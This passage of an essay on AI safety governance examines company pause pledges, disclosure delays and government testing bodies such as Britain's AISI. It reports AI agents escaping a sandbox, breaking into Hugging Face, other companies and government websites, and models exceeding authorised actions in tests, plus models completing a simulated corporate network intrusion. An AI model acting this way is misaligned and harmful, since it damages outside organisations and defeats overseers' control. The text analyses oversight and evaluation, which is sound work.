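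We shouldn't rely heavily on the grades themselves. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator and kept their individual marks private, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. The institute also has a stake in the subject. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

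The grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and what companies disclose, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Wang and colleagues' scores do too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come top in both, perhaps partly because they publish more.

The retreat from pause pledges is stronger evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing down in some circumstances. But the Future of Life Institute found that every offer depended on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms each could verify, and that no company had committed to stopping first. Within weeks of the index's publication, two of the companies had reasons to stop on their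 own.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company was moving resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to isolate it from the outside world. The pause covered two weeks of training for models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

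A longer pause followed in late September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. That week it also called off the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

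These decisions almost certainly cost OpenAI money, and no law required them. They are the best evidence so far that it will give something up for safety, but they came after embarrassing failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says the September pause directly followed several security breaches, including one in which an agent reached an outside chatbot service and users' images leaked, and others in which agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. Continuing as before was also a financial risk, because another incident could have led to lawsuits or a ban. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so shelving the new model protected OpenAI's customers as well as other people.

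OpenAI was also under other kinds of pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September, amid resignations and warnings from former researchers, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The company was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing, because it can use the freed computers to serve customers. We have no evidence that this was the reason for the pauses, but it makes them look like less of a sacrifice.

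Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. According to Webtekno, it was still unclear by early December whether the September pause had ended. Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4* reports another promise that requires no sacrifice until the company has to act on it: OpenAI says it would rather not build superintelligence at all than hand humanity's future to something people can't control.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer after disclosing intrusions by its own models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

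### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay in November came closer to what Adler wanted, because the company announced it in advance and said how long it would last. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve its defences against theft and make its models behave more reliably. The National quotes Amodei saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

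Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its employees' use of another while testing continued. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it lets a newly trained, more capable model help build more powerful ones. Researchers would use the time to look for problems that the model could pass on to its successors.

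These steps will cost Anthropic something, but probably less than it seems. Anthropic owes its suppliers around $8 billion for every six weeks, whether or not it trains a new model. But it can use the computers it is paying for to serve customers, and Sambad English reports that smaller research projects are continuing.

The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone. We would expect this gap if competition limits how cautious a company can be, since a legal rule would slow its rivals too. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer periods are "too fast", according to Common Dreams.

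It is harder to say whether outside pressure explains the delay. We can accept that no particular incident caused it, but Anthropic made the decision after months of incidents across the industry. Voters had just elected a Congress that had promised to act on AI, and Representative Casar and Senator Sanders had introduced a bill in September to halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it is already careful. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so investors who disliked it had already bought shares.

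People outside a company cannot see whether it has held off starting a training run. The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company might be able to confirm that it has, but Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has made enough progress.

Two of Anthropic's earlier decisions in 2026 meet the test better. In April, two months after dropping its pledge to pause, it released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The government did not restrict the model until June. Anyone who tried to buy access could see that Anthropic was turning away customers.

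Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. In this case, the outside pressure was to give up its limits. When interviewers later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic kept its commitment despite losing the contract, but it could not see everything the military did with its model.

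### How long companies took to disclose intrusions

A company that admits its AI has broken into someone else's systems may lose customers and face lawsuits. The people affected need to know quickly so that they can find out what the AI took and close the gap it used. How fast companies tell them is therefore a good test of whether companies will accept losses to protect outsiders.

Three cases from 2026 show how much the gap between an intrusion and its announcement varied:

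| Company | When its models broke in | Public announcement | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 21 July | The victim detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | The company reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google | May | 18 September | A newspaper asked about it |

OpenAI was the quickest to disclose. By its own account, it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. But Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the intrusion, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it.

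Anthropic's case is more encouraging in one way, because the company found the intrusions by searching its own records. Claude had broken into three organisations, which Anthropic declined to name. But the search came after OpenAI's problems had become news, and Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April. For up to about three months, Anthropic had either not noticed the intrusions or not disclosed them.

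Google took about four months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so the disclosure is better evidence of the effect of press scrutiny than of Google's self-governance.

The dates in the table do not show how honest each company was. A four-month delay could mean that a company monitored its models poorly and noticed the intrusion late, or that it noticed at once and stayed silent. It might also have told the victims privately long before it told the public. To compare companies fairly, we would need to know when each one learned of an intrusion and when it informed those affected. Unless a law sets a deadline, the company decides whether to publish either date. House Democrats have asked for a 48-hour deadline, but it would start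 when a company detects an incident, so a company that didn't look for intrusions could still comply.

Outsiders can sometimes detect an intrusion but may not be able to prove who was responsible. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. The methods resembled those of earlier OpenAI agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

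### Profit, rivalry or a change of mind

Some critics argue that companies could not keep safety commitments even if they wanted to, because only firms that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. They say investors and suppliers of computing power won't risk billions on a company that might refuse to sell what it builds for ethical reasons, when they could back a less scrupulous rival. They conclude that a safety framework lasts only until it becomes inconvenient, and that it does harm in the meantime by persuading legislators that someone is already dealing with the problem.

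These critics think companies' technical safety research is often valuable, since a more reliable model is also a better product. Their complaint is about promises that would limit the business.

Four companies have weakened their pause pledges, as this argument would predict. But its strict form is wrong, because Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract and kept Mythos from most customers, and investors still wanted far more of its shares than it had to sell. The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker form, because no company has so far lost its place among the leaders through restraint.

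The critics also predicted that public pressure would not make companies adopt or keep safety frameworks. They pointed to Meta, which had none in 2024 and did not seem to suffer for it. Meta has since published one, but the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may explain much of the change.

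Another explanation is rivalry between companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company stopped. According to Lawfare, none could be confident the others would follow, and each may think it is more careful than its competitors and so ought to keep going.

A small example shows how this explanation differs from one based on greed. Suppose two companies would each gain 2 if both paused, because a disaster would become less likely. A company that paused alone would lose 3, because it would fall behind while the danger continued. A company that carried on while its rival paused would gain 1, and if neither paused, neither would gain anything.

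If a company thinks there is a probability q that its rival will pause, then pausing is worth 2q − 3(1 − q), which is 5q − 3, and carrying on is worth q. Pausing is the better choice only if q is more than 75%, even though the company would prefer a joint pause to any other outcome.

Now suppose the company would gain 4 by carrying on while its rival pauses, because it could capture the whole market. It would gain only 2 if both paused, so it would do better to carry on even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

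A company in the first position needs a way to verify what its rival is doing, while a company in the second will cheat unless somebody can punish it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly place themselves in the first position and say they want common standards. If that is true, they should welcome strong verification and enforcement. But the essay OpenAI published on 30 November left open how anyone would enforce the limits it proposed, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), although the company had asked for mandatory national rules in September.

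Companies can also change their minds. People learned a great deal about AI between 2023 and 2026, and keeping a policy that now seemed likely to backfire would have been foolish. One sign of an honest change is that the company announces it and explains why, as Anthropic did in February, though it was less open about ASL-4. Another is that the company still makes sacrifices under the new policy, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November without waiting for anyone else. That decision seems to conflict with its earlier argument that pausing alone can make the world less safe, unless the company thinks a six-week delay is too short for less careful rivals to take the lead.

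No single motive explains all of these decisions. Thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious to outsiders. The second premise doesn't depend on which motive matters most, because a company that abandons a promise for good reasons leaves the public no better protected than one that abandons it for money.

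A company's lobbying may reveal more about its motives than its promises do. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals in November but told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the company had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block models except when catastrophe is imminent. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose it in practice. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether the company supports it.

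## What governments have been able to do on AI safety

Companies' promises would matter less if a government could test the models itself, do the research that companies neglect, or pay others to do it. The argument's fifth premise is that government is able and willing to do this work. Britain and the United States launched AI institutes around November 2023, so we can judge the premise on about three years of experience.

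### How Britain tests a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, and that is one-eighth of AISI's funding, AISI receives about $80 million a year.

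AISI asks companies for access to their models, and those that agree usually give it before release. In its main hacking tests, AISI's staff switch off the safeguards that would often make a model refuse the same requests from the public, because they want to know what the model could do if someone got around them.

AISI publishes many of its results and some of its tools. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. The test covers five languages and both text and speech.

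AISI can also work quickly. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, and AISI released its safety-test findings six days after the announcement. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Government tests help outsiders judge whether a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is telling the truth or advertising.

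Governments are also well placed to compare rival companies' models. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same comparison, but readers would have reason to doubt a company's evaluation of its competitors.

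### The Zero Energy test

After Mythos completed the simulated attack, AISI built a series of harder ones. The hardest was Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI had not planted a way in, so the model had to find one and take control of the research systems without human help.

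Building Zero Energy took five months. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had done so:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
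|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts on this network. The sample is small, but the model's true success rate is probably higher than 78%, because a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

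The result also depends on how much AISI was willing to spend on each run. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost at least about $168, so if AISI had stopped every run at that amount, it would have recorded success in only about half of them. With a $50 limit, roughly the cost of the fastest run, it might have recorded one success in twelve. AISI had warned in July that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

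Based on median costs, all 23 successful runs of Zero Energy cost only about $6,700 in total. The scarce resource was skilled people's time, and building the test took five months of it.

AISI itself reported several flaws in the test. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also smaller and simpler than those of most real companies.

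The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models, which could have done better with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide. But the results don't show that the models could break into any real company at least as easily. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably do that, but he still advised organisations to reassess their defences.

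Zero Energy is also much less useful now for comparing models. The older model failed every time and the two newer ones succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate cannot show which of the newer two is better, or how much better the next model is. AISI plans to strengthen the network and test models from one starting point outside it and one inside.

### Flaws that companies had missed

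The best reason to have an outside tester is that it may find something the company missed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked voluntarily with the British and American institutes in 2025 to strengthen their safeguards.

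That September, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI itself could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

A company wants to hear about flaws like these because they would harm its customers. We know less about what happens when a test finds something a company would rather keep quiet. AISI needs the company's permission to test its next model, so it has a reason to be tactful. In the Zero Energy test, AISI saw the models conduct original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. OpenAI may already have known that they could do this, in which case AISI's contribution was to make it public.

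### Access by consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This became a practical problem in 2026, although the main obstacle was another government.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* gave the reason that "they're American companies". The administration also wanted American systems to be secure before it let partners have the models.

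AISI kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The White House withdrew its request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. In April, AISI had needed six days to publish its findings on the original Mythos.

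The reversal allowed American companies to share models with Britain but did not require them to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that companies could do so without coming into conflict with the administration. Britain can therefore test the most capable American models only if both the company and the American government agree.

Companies still give AISI access to their models voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that the government was considering compulsory testing before release but had not announced a requirement. When Burnham called for international action on 30 November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street. A British law could make testing a condition of selling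 a model in Britain, but it would not have given AISI access to a model that Anthropic offered only to Americans.

Companies have their own reasons to agree to government tests. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford who worked at the American institute, gives two in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). A company can say that it isn't the only one checking its model, and the tests may help protect it from liability if something goes wrong.

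Reich often worried that people would mistake the tests for a certificate of safety, since the institute examined only a narrow range of dangers. The company would also have much less reason to volunteer for a test if it expected a result bad enough to delay a valuable product.

### The American institute

Congress never authorised the American institute or gave it its own funding, so the Commerce Department paid for it from its existing budget, with what Reich calls "couch change". Reich was about the fifth person to join, in April 2024. He thinks one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because he was on loan from Stanford.

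The small staff was responsible for improving the science of AI testing, designing and running tests, and spreading good methods to other countries. In November 2024 the institute helped launch an international network with ten government members. In March 2025 Reich said that, as far as he knew, no company had stopped cooperating after the change of administration, and most of the staff had stayed.

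The institute has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new remit that put serving industry first. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*), and by October the institute was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

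The changes in leadership are more worrying than the changes of name. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that two White House officials had already been helping to manage the centre for about six months. The move could give technical experts more influence over policy, and a White House official said it would solve coordination problems. But with $10 million a year, the centre cannot easily spare three senior people.

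The American centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which shows that it can do good technical work. But Congress and two administrations have given it little money, and the current administration has given it little stability. Either could change quickly, and $70 million a year would bring its budget up to AISI's.

### Research inside government

Testing models overlaps with safety research, because someone has to invent the tests. AISI's strongest research is on how finished models behave. Its large study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers found that the techniques that made models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

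Companies have little to gain from publishing that result, and Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on the subject. A government can pay for such a study because its citizens benefit from the answer, whether or not it makes a product look good.

A government also has less reason than a company to keep its tools to itself. AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Inspect is a public good, like Anthropic's Petri, because it saves each group from writing much the same software. AISI released more of its research software in June 2026.

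Research on how to train a safe model is harder for AISI because it often requires training many versions of a model. AISI can do this with small models, but it cannot be sure the results will hold for models as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It has no frontier model of its own and cannot afford to train one.

### Paying other people to do research

A government that can't do the research itself can pay universities, nonprofits or companies to do it. Britain has two substantial programmes with different aims.

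Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme at the research agency ARIA, tries to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Suppose an AI system will help run an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overload on a major line. The AI then proposes a way of running the grid and a proof that it will never cause an overload. A simple program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. This removes the need to trust the AI, but people still have to trust the mathematical model. If the engineers forgot that a line carries less power in hot weather, the grid could fail even though the proof was correct.

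Safeguarded AI is a form of safety by design, a topic on which companies have published very little.

AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and remain under human control. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million, and gives grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. It invites AI researchers and specialists from other fields, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

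Some of the fund's money comes from companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, when the fund grew to about £27 million. Their money lets the government support more research than it would alone. AISI runs the fund, rather than the companies, but if AISI came to depend on their money, it might hesitate to support work that could embarrass them.

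Other governments have smaller or older programmes. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, with help from a charitable funder.

Anthropic's cloud contracts, which cost about $5 million an hour, give a sense of scale:

| Programme | Money at launch | In US dollars, roughly | Equivalent in Anthropic's cloud costs |
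|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | $78 million | 15 hours |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | $36 million | 7 hours |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £15 million | $20 million | 4 hours |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million | $20 million | 4 hours |

Together, the four amounts, which are spread over several years, would pay Anthropic's cloud bill for about 30 hours. This comparison exaggerates the gap in safety research, because Anthropic uses most of that computing power to train and run commercial products. Companies don't publish their safety spending in a form that would allow a fairer comparison.

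A small fund can still matter if it chooses its topics well. Another $20 million for human feedback research would add little to what companies already do to improve their products. The same money could pay for more research on a neglected topic, such as safety by design, than the leading companies have published. Most of the projects are recent, so it is too early to say whether these programmes have chosen well.

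Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI didn't become a research funder, because it could overstretch its technical staff. They want it to work with ARIA to choose what to study. That seems sensible if the same people would judge grant applications and test models. An agency like ARIA also needs some experts, but it doesn't have to test every new model within days.

### Pay, computing power and speed

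David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, told Canada's parliament that AI companies can pay much higher salaries than governments because investors hope to make trillions of dollars. He said the resulting imbalance in talent would take a long time to correct, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

If a leading researcher costs $1 million a year, the entire budget of Britain's AISI would pay for 80 and that of the US centre for ten, with nothing left for computers. By comparison, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

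The engineer Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure industry and knows government supercomputing, is even more doubtful. A 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposed that the American government build its own AI, from chips to applications. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood), he calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and says there is no such thing as "more affordable mission-driven staff" in AI. He thinks governments will keep losing experts to companies unless they offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports their best people.

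AISI is a partial counterexample. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do. It can offer staff early access to several rival companies' models, which no company can. But Lockwood was criticising a plan to build AI, which would take thousands of engineers, while a good testing team might need a hundred people. A few talented people may accept less money for unusual work, but we shouldn't expect thousands to.

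The gap in computing power also matters less for research that uses existing models than for research that involves training new ones. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has about 5,400 AI chips, while the largest company data centres have hundreds of thousands. Zero Energy cost a few thousand dollars to run because OpenAI had already paid to train the models AISI used.

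Krueger thinks independent experts should see what data a company used, how it trained the model and how it monitors people's use of it, because testing the finished model isn't enough. The hidden-goal experiment by Marks and colleagues supports this view, since the only team that failed was the one without this kind of access. More computing power would not give a government this access, because the information belongs to the company.

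Speed is the hardest limit to judge. AISI can report on a new model within days, but a hard test takes months to build and may be out of date as soon as it is used. A government can prepare by building several tests of increasing difficulty, as AISI has done since April. It can do less about its own slow procedures, such as security clearance. A new employee who needs clearance may wait six months to a year, and by then companies may have released several new models.

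### Contractors, secrets and national laboratories

Governments can hire contractors instead of employing every expert they need. AISI built Zero Energy with a private contractor. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million for outside help in assessing dangers from advanced AI, including biological weapons and loss of human control. Contractors can pay market salaries, and the government needs only enough experts of its own to choose the contractors and judge their work.

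Lockwood points to the US Department of Energy as a model. Its supercomputers are among the most powerful in the world, but companies such as IBM and HPE build them, and a nonprofit runs Oak Ridge, one of its main laboratories. The nonprofit is UT-Battelle, formed by the University of Tennessee and the research institute Battelle.

Governments also know things that companies don't. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees attacks that victims never make public. A government that has designed nuclear weapons can judge whether a model's answer about them is dangerous, while a company may not be legally allowed to hold the information it would need to check. This advantage is greatest for weapons and hacking. It is much smaller for judging whether a future model might deceive its makers, because intelligence agencies have no secret experience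 of such systems.

The American nuclear weapons laboratories are the strongest precedent for research under government control. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia engineers most of the rest, including the devices that prevent an accidental explosion. The government owns Sandia but has always hired contractors to manage it. The telephone company AT&T ran it from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit or a fee, and a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell runs it today.

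Sandia shows that a government can sustain excellent safety engineering for decades, with or without a profit-seeking contractor, but also that good research does not guarantee adoption. In the 1970s its engineers developed better ways to stop a weapon from detonating in a fire or a plane crash, then spent years trying to persuade officials to put them in older weapons. Nobody would have lost profits by agreeing, but the armed forces wanted to spend the money on other things.

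Companies are in a stronger position in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. The government owned the weapons and the secrets, and few private firms wanted to hire bomb designers. In AI, companies own the leading models and compete for the researchers a public laboratory would need. To give such a laboratory the position Sandia has in nuclear weapons, a government would have to take over much of the industry or outspend it.

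AISI's record is good evidence for a government role in testing models, at least for dangers, such as hacking, that testers can measure and intelligence agencies understand. Testing takes tens of millions of dollars a year, a modest number of very good people and access to the models. Britain has the money and the people but still has to ask companies for access. Funding outside research is promising because the money has gone to neglected topics, but the case for it is less certain because we don't yet know what the research has produced. Governments can also study finished models well with their own staff, but they still depend on the companies for research that requires training a frontier model or seeing inside one.

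## How the work could be divided between companies, governments and independent evaluators

Governments can compel companies to act, but companies have the models, the records and most of the experts. Several arrangements try to combine governments' legal power with companies' resources and expertise, often with an independent evaluator, an organisation outside both that tests models or investigates incidents. How well these arrangements protect the public depends on who does the testing, who pays for it, who may publish the results, and who can stop a model's release or use.

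### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, and that the going price was often below the cost of taking the measurements.

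They ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

- The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
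- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

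Pollution at the plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that drop would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The fall in pollution probably depended on a regulator that punished bad results, and most American AI evaluators have no such regulator backing them.

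Repeat visits would also be harder to copy in AI. Technicians who measure the same smoke can compare numbers, but a second look at an AI evaluation might not expose a softened report, because two evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its makers. Suppose an evaluator could earn $1 million in repeat business by softening a report, and one report in five gets a second look. If the second look always exposes a softened report, honesty is more profitable only if the evaluator would lose more than $5 million when caught. If it exposes only half of softened reports, the loss would have to exceed $10 million. The case for having someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator is therefore at least as strong in AI as in Gujarat.

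### What the state loses when it delegates

American aviation is an example of a government keeping its legal powers but letting the company do most of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies every new type of airliner. For decades it has let manufacturers' own employees do part of this work on its behalf, because they know the designs best and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were in this programme, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

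The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing's early safety documents described a system that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

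The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. A committee of the House of Representatives also investigated, and its 2020 report cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

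The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft at any point, and after the second crash it kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months. But it didn't know enough about the flaw to see a reason to stop Boeing earlier. We can't be certain that government engineers would have caught the flaw, and American airlines had an excellent safety record during the decades of delegation. But a government that left AI testing to companies and kept only a veto would run the same risk, and with a staff as small as the American AI institute's, it would start with even less knowledge. In 2020, Congress kept the system of delegation but changed it. The FAA now approves the individual company employees who act for it, and the law forbids their managers from interfering with that work.

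### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are one way to maintain knowledge outside an AI company. They are outsiders who gain that knowledge by working inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this. Until recently, they mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo is itself an evaluator and stands to gain from the practice, but its Hugging Face example is hard to rebut.

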